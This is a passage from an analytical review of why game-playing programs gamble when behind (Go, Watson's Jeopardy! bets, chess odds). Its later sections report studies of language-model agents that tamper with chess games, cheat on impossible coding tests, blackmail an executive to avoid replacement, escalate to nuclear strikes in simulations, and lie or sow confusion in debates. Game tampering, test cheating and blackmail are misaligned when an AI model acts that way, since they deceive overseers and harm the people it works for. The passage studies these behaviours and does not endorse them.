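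The search uses the same rule for the opponent's replies, so it spends some playouts on bad replies, which count toward a move's average. Suppose AlphaGo is losing, and a quiet move wins 5% of the time. A threat wins 90% of the time if the opponent ignores it, but only 3% of the time if the opponent answers correctly. The opponent will answer correctly, so the threat is worth 3%. But if 4% of the playouts after the threat explore replies that ignore it, the threat's average is 0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 90% = 6.5%, and the program ranks the threat above the quiet move.

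In this example, the program prefers the threat once the opponent ignores it in more than 2.3% of the playouts. A program that is ahead is much less vulnerable to this error. Suppose a quiet move wins 90% of the time, and a threat wins 88% if the opponent answers it and 99% if not. An answered threat is still 2 percentage points worse than the quiet move, but the program will prefer it only if the opponent ignores it in more than 18% of the playouts. So a program with this flaw plays solidly when ahead and wildly when behind, as a strategic gambler would, although its wild moves lower its chance of winning.

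Kierulf proposes treating the reply to a threat as a yes-or-no decision and assuming that the opponent makes the better choice, which gives the correct value of 3%. A longer search also helps, because it sends a growing share of the playouts to the correct reply.

Threats can also mislead a search through the *horizon effect*. Suppose a program looks 20 moves ahead and sees a loss on the 19th. A threat and its answer add two moves, which pushes the loss to the 21st, beyond the point where the search stops. The program then rates the position as better, although the loss is only delayed, and may play one useless threat after another.

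Programs also have trouble comparing moves of any kind in lost positions. Baudiš (2011) attributes unreasonable play in very good and very bad positions to a low signal-to-noise ratio. A program that estimates win probabilities by playing random games to the end needs about 200 games per move for the difference between 45% and 55% to equal two standard errors, and nearly 2,000 for the difference between 2% and 3%. With far fewer games, its choice between two moves in a lost position is close to random.

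### Pretending that the game is close

One remedy is to change the score inside the program. In Go, White receives some points, called *komi*, as compensation for moving second. A program that is 10 points behind can award itself 10 extra points and then look for moves that win under the adjusted score. This makes the game close, so good moves stand out from bad ones again. Baudiš calls the method *dynamic komi* because the program varies the number of points during the game.

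Dynamic komi also helps a program that is far ahead. Baudiš remarks that a large handicap in the computer's favour can in some sense be a disadvantage against a strong human, because every move seems to win and the program plays carelessly. Taking points away from itself makes the program defend its lead. *MCTS with Information Sharing*, Baudiš's thesis about the Go program Pachi, reports test games that showed a positive effect for dynamic komi and two other techniques.

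Dynamic komi removes the incentive to gamble as well as the noise. In the normal formula from the theory section, a player with an average margin of zero wins half the time however widely the margin varies. A program that is 10 points behind and has given itself 10 points has an average adjusted margin of zero, so it gains nothing from extra variance. It plays sensible moves, stays about 10 points behind, and can catch up only if the opponent makes a mistake. If the opponent makes none, the program loses by 10 points, which is a draw under its adjusted score. To have any chance against a careful opponent, it has to withdraw the extra points while there is still time to start a fight.

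Kierulf reports that SmartGo uses the technique, but he did not expect it to work for AlphaGo. AlphaGo's value network was trained only to predict which side was likely to win, and it could not estimate how a few extra points would change that prediction.

### SAI: measuring the effect of a false estimate

SAI, a program for Go on a small 9×9 board, estimates that change directly. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, model the probability of winning with x bonus points as

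1 / (1 + exp(−β(m + x))),

where m is the predicted final margin and β measures how certain the prediction is. The neural network estimates both for each position. To teach it, they restarted some training games from the middle, with the komi changed so that the position was even.

In a lost position, choosing a better move changes the win probability given by the formula very little. A gain in points that would raise the probability from 45% to 55% in an even position raises it only from 2% to 3% in a lost one.

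A setting called λ controls how far SAI's working estimate departs from its actual win probability. At λ = 0, the two are the same. At λ = 1, SAI averages the win probability over all bonuses from zero to the one that would make the game even. At λ = 0.5, the range ends at the bonus that would bring the win probability halfway to 50%. For example, if SAI is 6.4 points behind and β is 0.5, it wins 4% of the time. Halfway from there to 50% is 27%, which takes a bonus of 4.4 points, so SAI rates moves by their average win probability over all bonuses from 0 to 4.4 points.

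Morandin and colleagues tested whether raising λ would help strong versions of SAI recover from a severe handicap. The opponent, a much weaker version, started with two extra stones on the board, and the strong version, playing White, received 6.5 points in return. Two of the three strong versions won less than 5% of these games at λ = 0, but 12.0% and 22.5% at λ = 0.5. The third, which had won more often at λ = 0, did not improve, and raising λ to 1 did not help any version further. With milder handicaps, the results were inconsistent.

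Against an equal opponent, the same setting made SAI win far fewer games. Playing Black against itself, with a komi that slightly favoured White, SAI won 30.0% of games at λ = 0 but only 11.5% at λ = 1, averaged over three versions of the program. When the setting was switched on only if SAI estimated its chance of winning at more than 50%, Black won 29.3% of games, so nearly all of the drop had come from using the false estimate while behind.

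A program that is losing to an equal opponent therefore does better if its estimate shows that it is losing. The experiment does not show how this changes its play, but the program probably takes risks that one playing for points would avoid. Against a much weaker opponent, safe play can work better, because the opponent will make mistakes anyway. Morandin and colleagues suggest that SAI play for points while it is far behind and return to its true estimate once the opponent's mistakes have made the game close again.

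They also measured carelessness in winning positions. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo's successor, aims only to win. It beat the weak version of SAI in all 200 games, and a strong version of SAI with λ = 1 won 194 against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs examined 20 games from each set without knowing which program had won them. They put Leela Zero's average winning margin at 6.3 points and the strong SAI's at 16.0, and found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 55% of Leela Zero's games and 90% of SAI's. Leela Zero gave up points when it was winning easily, so moves that lose points in lost positions need not be gambles either.

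### KataGo: a price for losing by more

KataGo keeps the true win probability and adds a smaller reward for score. If x is the final margin, KataGo receives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The number b is the width of the board, normally 19. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the score. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 afterwards.

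Wu added the extra term to make KataGo more useful to people analysing their games and better at handicap games. The arctangent is steepest near x₀ and flattens out on both sides, so the term rewards KataGo for picking up likely points even when it is far behind, but gives it little reward for chasing an unlikely huge gain or avoiding an unlikely huge loss. Near x₀, one point is worth as much as two thirds of a percentage point of win probability.

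The formula can make a long-shot gamble worse than a small loss. For a player who only wants to win, move Y (a 1-point win in one game out of twenty, otherwise a 21-point loss) is better than move X (a 4-point loss). But if c is 0.4 and KataGo expects to lose by 4 points (x₀ = −4), move X is worth −1. Move Y is worth 1.07 when it wins and −1.19 when it loses, which averages to −1.07, so X is better. Y would have to win more than about 8% of the time to be the better move.

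KataGo will still take a gamble that raises its win probability enough. The score term cannot fall below −0.4, and each percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02, so a gamble that raises the win probability by more than 20 percentage points always beats a safe move that leads to the expected score.

It is unclear how much this term changes KataGo's results, because Wu did not train a version without it. He did train a version whose network did not learn to predict the final score or who will own each point on the board. That version was 190 rating points weaker after about two days of training, but the change affected only what the network learns to predict, not KataGo's objective.

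KataGo also trains on more losing positions than its predecessors did. AlphaZero's training games ended when the losing side resigned, so its network trained on few hopeless positions. KataGo plays every training game to the end, and in 5% of them one side starts with extra moves. It uses less computation when one side's chance of winning has stayed below 5% for several turns, and it trains on fewer of those positions. Wu still expects them to have some value, since the score term helps the network learn which moves are better even when the result is settled.

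### Rewarding the score alone

A simpler idea is to maximise the average margin instead of the chance of winning. This discourages hopeless gambles, but a player may also give up a certain half-point win for a plan like the attack in xela's example, which has a better average margin but loses nine games out of ten.

The results of aiming for score instead of a win differ between games. Pasqualini and colleagues trained a program called Leela Zero Score to predict score differences in 9×9 Go, and it stopped improving while it was still weaker than SAI. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two versions of a tree search in Carcassonne, a board game in which players draw and place tiles. The version rewarded for the difference in scores beat the version rewarded for winning by 48 games to 2 when it moved second, and by 45 to 4 when it moved first.

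Both versions had only 400 simulations. A score carries more information than a win or loss, which probably matters most when the search is short. If so, a win-or-lose objective can make a program weaker because the program gets less information from each game, even if it takes no extra risks.

### Watson's bets

Some programs take risks because their designers worked out when risks would help them win. IBM's Watson, which played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, is a clear example because players have to bet money on their own answers. Three contestants compete, and the one with the most money wins. Only the player who finds a hidden clue called a Daily Double may answer it, and that player chooses how much to bet. In the final round, everyone bets in secret on one last clue.

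Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, describe how Watson chose its bets. A neural network, trained on millions of simulated games, estimated the probability V of winning from any set of scores. For a clue that Watson expected to answer correctly with probability p, the value of a bet was

p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet).

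Watson calculated this for every allowed bet and, apart from some limits on risk, chose the highest.

The same analysis covers a human Jeopardy! contestant who found the last Daily Double with $10,400, against opponents with $11,400 and $9,400. The contestant bet $1,000, which gives a 39% chance of winning the game after a correct answer and 31% after a wrong one. Betting everything gives a 70% chance after a correct answer and 3% after a wrong one. A contestant who is 70% sure of the answer wins 36.6% of the time with the small bet and 49.9% with the large one.

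At 70% confidence, the large bet also earns more money on average, so choosing it is not yet a financial sacrifice. But by the same figures, the large bet gives a better chance of winning the game than the small one whenever the contestant is more than about 47.5% sure. At 48%, betting everything is a gamble in the strict sense, because it loses an average of $416 but slightly improves the chance of winning.

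Human contestants bet too little. In more than 2,200 past episodes, players who were behind bet an average of $3,120 on the last Daily Double, while the analysis recommended $6,970. Leaders bet $2,590 and should have bet $5,380. Betting too little lowered trailing players' chance of winning by about 5 percentage points per bet, compared with 1 or 2 for leaders. The researchers could not observe how confident each contestant was, so they calculated upper and lower limits instead of one exact figure. They suggest that contestants underestimate their own accuracy, cannot work out the odds in their heads, or know that a large bet is right but are afraid to make it.

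These contestants bet more when they were behind, as the theory predicts, but only about $500 more. The difference recommended in the analysis was about $1,600.

Watson's confidence threshold for answering ordinary clues also changed with the score. It normally buzzed if its confidence was at least 50%. In one simulated situation, a $2,000 clue remained before the final round and the opponents had $13,000 and $6,600. Watson should buzz at only 12% confidence if it had slightly less than $13,000, but needed 65% if it had slightly more. In the extreme case, a player who doesn't answer the last clue correctly will enter the final round with less than half the leader's score and be unable to catch up. That player should buzz at any level of confidence, which the team calls a "desperation buzz".

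Leaders sometimes have reason to guess blindly too. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, with an $800 clue left. The best confidence threshold for answering was zero, because a correct answer would have secured the win and a wrong one would have left Watson no worse off than staying silent. Either way, the second-placed player would have had to answer correctly to stay in the game.

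A deliberate mistake can be the right move. The puzzle editor Peter Gordon sent the Watson team a position in which Watson has $6,000, its main rival has $10,000, and the last clue before the final round is a Daily Double. Gordon recommended betting $1,000 and answering wrongly on purpose, which would leave Watson with $5,000, exactly half the leader's score. The leader can guarantee at least a tie by betting nothing in the final. If the leader does so, Watson can tie for first by betting everything and answering correctly, and on *Jeopardy!* a tie for first counts as a win. Judging whether a strange move is senseless therefore requires knowing exactly which results count as wins. In Skinner's basketball model, a team never gains by missing on purpose, because no such rule rewards it.

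Maximising the win probability led Watson to take what Tesauro and colleagues call "a frightening amount of risk". Because the estimates behind the bets could be wrong, the team added a penalty for variance and a limit on how much win probability one bet could put at stake. These changes cut the average risk of a Daily Double bet from 16.4% to 11.3%, and lowered the chance of winning a whole game by only 0.3 percentage points. For example, when Watson had $11,000 against two opponents with $4,200 each, the changes reduced its bet from $9,300 to $6,700 and its chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%. Many bets of different sizes give almost the same chance of winning, so a designer can often remove a good deal of risk with little effect on that chance.

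### Chess programs that start a piece down

Strong chess players have long given weaker ones a head start by removing one of their own pieces, which is called giving odds. An extra knight normally decides a game between equals, so a program that starts a knight down can win only through its opponent's mistakes, which are the source of variance in any game without dice.

Ordinary chess engines handle losing positions badly. They learn from games between equally strong players, and against an equal player every move from such a position loses. Their usual estimates therefore barely distinguish between moves, as in a lost game of Go. Engines can compensate with a setting called *contempt*, which makes them treat the opponent as weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a version that adjusts Leela's predicted chances of a win, a draw and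 a loss. In an example from *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a contempt of 100 makes Leela treat Black as rated 2800 and White as rated 2700, which raises Black's predicted winning chances and lowers White's.

Contempt and dynamic komi both bring the program's estimate back to a range where it can tell moves apart. Dynamic komi does this by adding imaginary points to the score, while contempt reflects a real fact about the opponent if the person who set it judged the opponent correctly. The program can then look for positions in which this opponent is most likely to make a mistake. If the opponent is stronger than expected, the same moves will make the program lose faster.

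The project now runs a family of programs that play at odds on the chess site Lichess. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they began when a team member suggested that contempt would make Leela play much better when giving odds. The first, LeelaKnightOdds, played more than 1,800 matches in about three months. A version that gives a rook followed in February 2024 (Leela Chess Zero, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, 2024).

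The best settings were nearly the same whichever piece was missing. In Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the team infers that the main purpose of contempt is to let the program open the game reasonably and avoid forced exchanges. Each exchange simplifies the game and leaves the opponent fewer chances to go wrong. The adjusted network was still not good enough for the largest handicaps, so the team later switched to a neural network made specifically for odds games.

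Leela is so much better than most people that it may be the favourite even without a knight. Keeping the pieces on the board is therefore often a favourite's strategy rather than a desperate underdog's, because a longer and more complicated game gives Leela more chances to use its skill. Skinner's weaker basketball team wanted a shorter game, to give the better team fewer such chances. A debater who argues much better than its opponent but has to defend a wrong answer is in a similar position to Leela, and may do best to keep many issues open instead of relying on one lie.

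The size of the handicap a strong program can overcome is still changing. For decades, a master who started a rook ahead was considered certain to beat any program in classical chess. After a recent event in Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project says this is no longer guaranteed.

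## Language-model agents that expect to lose

A Go program pursues the objective its designers gave it, but a language model's behaviour has several sources. The model first learns to predict text written by people, including stories about people who cheat when they are losing. Further training then rewards it for answers that people like or that pass automatic checks, and finally it receives an instruction to win in its prompt.

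A language-model agent that cheats when it expects to lose may have calculated that cheating gives it a better chance of winning. If so, it should stop cheating when honest play has better odds. It may instead be imitating desperate people, in which case it should cheat more when its situation sounds more desperate. Or it may be repeating tricks that earned rewards in training, and then it should cheat on tasks like those it was trained on, whether it is ahead or behind.

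### Cheating against a stronger chess engine

In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had language models play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. The models could tamper with the game instead of playing it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials without any prompting. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tampered only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

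The phrase "without prompting" does not specify when in the game the tampering began. This matters because a model that tampers immediately has not fallen behind. It may be responding to the strength of its opponent, since a language model has almost no chance of beating Stockfish even from a level position.

Tampering late in a game would not show that trailing causes it either. A model with a constant 2% chance of tampering on each move would tamper in half of its games by move 34, usually from a bad position. To show that trailing matters, researchers would have to compare the tampering rate per move in good and bad positions, ideally against an engine the model can sometimes beat.

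The hint comes closer to testing the effect of expecting to lose, because it changes the model's estimate of its chances without changing the board. As with the lying debaters discussed earlier, it lowers the estimate of p, the chance of winning honestly, so a trick with a small chance of success becomes worthwhile. But telling a player that normal play will fail also suggests trying something else. A fair control would hint that other methods exist while saying that normal play also has a good chance.

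### Programming tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks with no honest way to pass. They took tasks that come with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a second test that conflicted with the first. They told the models that the instructions took priority, so any model that passed the tests had cheated.

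The chance of passing honestly, p, is zero in every task, so a model whose only goal is to pass should try any trick that might work. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks that involved repairing real software, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. Since p was zero in both sets, hopelessness alone cannot explain how often it cheated. The software repairs gave it more files and tools to work with, and perhaps more ways to cheat.

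The wording of the prompt also affected how often the models cheated. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On software repairs, stricter wording had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether repeated failure encourages cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on software repairs from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models may become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But the rate counts only successful cheating, and extra attempts let a model fix a trick that did not work. If models tried to cheat on 38% of tasks from the start and their first trick worked 87% of the time, fixing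 the failed tricks would raise the rate from 33% to 38% without any change in their willingness to cheat.

Better evidence comes from letting the models flag a task for human review, which ended the attempt at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Flagging a task guarantees that the model does not pass it, so a model aiming only to pass would never do it. GPT-5 and o3 evidently gave some weight to the instructions as well as to passing. Without the option, a model that explained the problem honestly still had to continue and received another report of failed tests.

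These tasks differ from a zero-sum contest because nobody gains when the model fails, and no opponent is watching for cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested other language models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems and 42–65% on software repairs. Even if every cheat caught counted as a failure, a model that had no chance of passing honestly would still gain from cheating, because at least 11% of its cheats would go undetected.

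The tasks also include none in which the model is in the position of a player who is ahead. Testing whether being behind leads to more cheating would require similar tasks that the model could pass honestly, to see whether it cheated less on them. The original tasks would work, but a passing score on those could come from either an honest solution or a cheat, which is why the researchers made the tasks impossible.

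### A representation of desperation

Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for the source of such behaviour inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed patterns that also occur in neutral text, which left a list of numbers, called a vector, for each emotion.

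Researchers can measure how closely the model's activations match a vector at any point. They can also add the vector to the activations, which is called steering, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a model attempting programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The match with the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the cheating solution passed the tests. Steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering it towards "calm" reduced it.

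The same two vectors also changed how often the model blackmailed someone. In this test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

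Steering is good evidence of a cause because it changes the model's behaviour while the task stays the same. It doesn't change the odds that a trick or honest work will succeed, so a model that only compared those odds should not react. The results therefore suggest that the model is imitating human desperation rather than calculating its chances. They are not conclusive, because characters in stories about desperation usually have few options left, so the vector may partly represent the belief that ordinary methods will fail. Adding it would then work like the hint in the chess study. Asking the steered model to estimate its chances would help to distinguish the two explanations.

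Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything, and they did not find a lasting mood. The vectors represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, so the rise after each failure may not resemble a person's growing frustration.

Other emotions had effects that are harder to explain as calculation. In the blackmail test, a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so a loss of hesitation can have the same result as desperation. Under "desperate" steering, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so its writing does not always show the cause.

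### Nuclear crises with a deadline

A contest between models comes closer to the theory. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. A side won outright by gaining a five-point lead in territory. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

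Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve used scenarios with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

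Only GPT-5.2 changed much. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning). In one game, a winner-take-all competition for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

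Escalation in Payne's game does more than increase variance. By rule, the side that escalates further gains territory, so a leader benefits from escalating too. The main drawback is damage to both sides' forces, which matters less with fewer turns left and not at all on the last one. A deadline therefore gives both sides a reason to escalate, so escalation by the trailing side is not necessarily a gamble, though it looks like one.

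The deadline scenarios also had more alarming instructions. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

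Being behind and knowing which turn was the last were not enough by themselves to make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons. In one of the games without a deadline, it played against itself for all 40 turns. One side slowly lost territory, but neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Both sides knew about the 40-turn limit, so the losing side had as little to gain from restraint on the last turn as GPT-5.2 had in the competition for minerals.

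The most extreme outcomes are weak evidence of desperation. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. One of these cases came on turn 5 of a scenario with a 15-turn limit, too early to be a last-minute gamble. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on turn 4 of the same scenario.

The models' written reasons are also uncertain evidence of how they decided. Before acting, each model had to predict its opponent's move, and the prompt told it to explain why it accepted the risk if it planned to match or exceed that move. GPT-5.2's remark about certain defeat may describe how it decided or may be the kind of justification the prompt asked for.

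Payne suggests that training on human ratings, which tends to discourage aggressive answers, made GPT-5.2 unlikely to escalate, but that the threat of defeat could overcome this restraint. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, a model that seems restrained in ordinary tests could behave very differently when it is about to lose.

### Races that record who is ahead

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) directly measured how risk-taking varied with a player's position. They had language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed for people, in which Unsafe development is faster but can make a winner lose everything. Some races had three to five players, all run by the same model. Some prompts also described the player's attitude to risk.

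| Model and described attitude | Unsafe choices by leaders | Unsafe choices in the middle | Unsafe choices in last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, none | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

The first row fits the theory, but the pattern reverses when the prompt describes a less cautious player, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly responds to position. Pham and colleagues attribute the reversal to a bias also present in the human version, where players inclined to choose Unsafe tend to become leaders.

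That bias should have hidden an effect of trailing in the first row, so the 13-point difference there is more interesting. But the row combines races with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, and players who tie for first all count as leaders. If everyone plays safe, everyone ties for first, so a player can be last only after someone has taken risks. That may happen more often in races with a low maximum risk.

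Suppose a model chooses Unsafe 40% of the time in low-risk races and 10% of the time in high-risk ones, whatever its position. If three quarters of its choices from last place come from low-risk races, but only a third of its choices from the lead do, it will choose Unsafe 32.5% of the time in last place and 20% of the time in the lead. These rates almost exactly match the first row, even though position has no effect in this example. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have to assign positions at random or compare players within the same level of risk. Even then, a player certain to lose the race would have a reason to choose Unsafe that involves no gamble.

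It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When the researchers tested a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22.2% of the time and expected payoffs 16.7% of the time.

Combining results from contests between different models can also hide how each model responds to losing. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of the time in mixed competition, while the more conservative Gemini and Qwen models won 8.1% and 12.1%. If cautious models are also behind more often during play, the combined results would make trailing players look cautious, even if each model took more risk when it was losing.

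### Calculation, imitation or habit

Trained reward-seeking probably best explains much of the cheating on programming tasks. Developers often reward models in training for passing tests, so a model that found a trick for passing them would have learned to use it again. Zhong and colleagues observe that more capable models generally cheated more, but that the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. This suggests that cheating depends on training as well as ability. The chess results also suggest that training matters, since developers usually train reasoning models heavily on problems with checkable answers. But reasoning models may simply be better at noticing that they can tamper with the game.

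Anthropic's steering experiments are the best evidence for imitation, and the race run by Pham and colleagues provides some indirect support. Among the models they tested with the full range of described attitudes, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The incentives stayed the same, so the models were playing the character in the prompt. The support is indirect because being described as a bold player is different from being in a losing position.

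Some evidence also points to calculation. In two-player races without a described attitude, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high, which is roughly the best policy given the payoffs. However, it was responding to the level of risk, not to its position in the race. GPT-5.2's decision to strike on the last turn could also reflect calculation, but it could instead be a response to the scenario's alarming wording.

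None of these studies shows that the same model becomes more willing to cheat or gamble because it has fallen behind. A direct test could start a model from chess positions that it wins 10% or 60% of the time against a suitable engine, and offer a forbidden trick that wins the game 30% of the time and otherwise loses it. A model that calculates its odds would use the trick only from the 10% positions, while one with a trained habit would use it from both. A model that imitates desperation would use it more often when the prompt made the situation sound hopeless, even from the 60% positions. Each model would also have to estimate its chances before it moved, because an overconfident model may not realise that it is losing.

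## Experiments with language-model debaters

Researchers have trained language models to debate since at least 2023, but none of the main experiments compares how the same debater argues when winning and when losing. Evidence on whether losing debaters lie out of desperation therefore has to come from results collected for other purposes, such as debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning and changes in their arguments during training.

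### Do debaters know when they are losing?

A debater that always believes it is ahead has no strategic reason to gamble. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured language models' confidence by having ten of them debate policy in three rounds. After writing each speech, a model rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. It had read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds, but not from the current round. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four versions of the experiment.

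| Version | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model; the prompt calls them equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, but the prompt gives each a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies of one model that see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

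Only one side can win a debate, so the debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. In debates between different models, the estimates averaged 83% by the closing speeches. The models grew more confident even though they were reading objections to their own case.

Stating the odds in the prompt brought the opening estimates down to 50% on average, although they rose again later. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled opponent left the opening estimate at 63.9%, but it then rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. Asking models to consider why their opponent might win led to the smallest rise, about 3 points.

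There are some exceptions to the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening estimates of its chance of beating an equally capable copy of itself averaged only 43% and varied widely, so it must sometimes have rated itself as behind.

Prasad and Nguyen could not check whether losing debaters were less confident than winning ones, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The debaters were models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer models may judge their chances better.

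Models can be just as overconfident that their answers are right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied copies of a model that discuss a problem together instead of competing. On one set of mathematics problems, a Ministral model's stated confidence averaged 98.1%, but only 14.4% of its answers were correct. Discussion also made confidence less informative. When a Qwen model checked its own work alone, it was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but after discussion the difference was 1.4 points.

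Overconfidence should make gambling rarer, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a debater has a 20% chance of winning honestly and a 30% chance of winning with a lie. If it knew this, it would lie. If it thinks its honest chance is 80%, it will stay honest unless it expects the lie to do better. But a debater that overrates its honest arguments may overrate its lies too, and if it thinks the lie has an 85% chance, it will still lie. Prasad and Nguyen asked only for the overall chance of winning, so we can't tell from their results whether debaters overrate both.

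Training can also teach a debater to bluff in weak positions that it does not recognise as weak, because the reward depends on what works there, whatever the debater believes. If models become better at judging their chances, the strategic incentive to gamble will grow, because they will notice more positions where gambling helps.

### Rewards based on the judge's confidence

Irving, Christiano and Amodei mentioned graded payoffs as a possible remedy for risk-taking in 2018. Some of the first researchers to train language-model debaters used graded payoffs from the start.

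*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a design in which a judge chooses between two answers, each defended by one debater. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater defending A receives a small positive reward and the other debater a small negative one. The payoff is zero-sum and depends on how confident the judge is, so a lie helps a debater only if it raises the judge's confidence in that debater's answer on average.

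Bowman wants judges to stay at 50% unless a debater has given them fully satisfactory reasons to move, even if one debater argued much better than the other. A debater who would otherwise end at 10% can then gain 40 percentage points by confusing the judge. Causing confusion may be safer for the debater than telling a bold lie, and just as unhelpful to the judge.

Bowman's group first tried debate with people in all the roles, and with praise and cookies as the reward. The debaters could read a long story, while the judges saw only excerpts that the debaters chose. By the later stages, judges answered about 84% of questions correctly, but on 6% or 7% they were confident in the wrong answer.

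Bowman also reports early results from training Claude 2 to debate. Training made debaters better at winning whichever answer they defended, and he says the judge became more accurate too. But Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the project did not show a significant increase in accuracy.

They then found a significant increase in the judge's accuracy themselves, of 4 percentage points, after training a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained to give well-calibrated credences. They rewarded each speech according to the judge's average final credence in the speaker's answer, estimated from sample continuations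 of the debate. Accuracy did not improve when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

Arnesen and colleagues did not measure lying. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. This is encouraging, but they could still have quoted selectively. The judge was just as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither side could reply, as in two-turn debates. Refutation therefore seems to have changed few verdicts, and the risk of being exposed by the opponent probably did little to deter lying.

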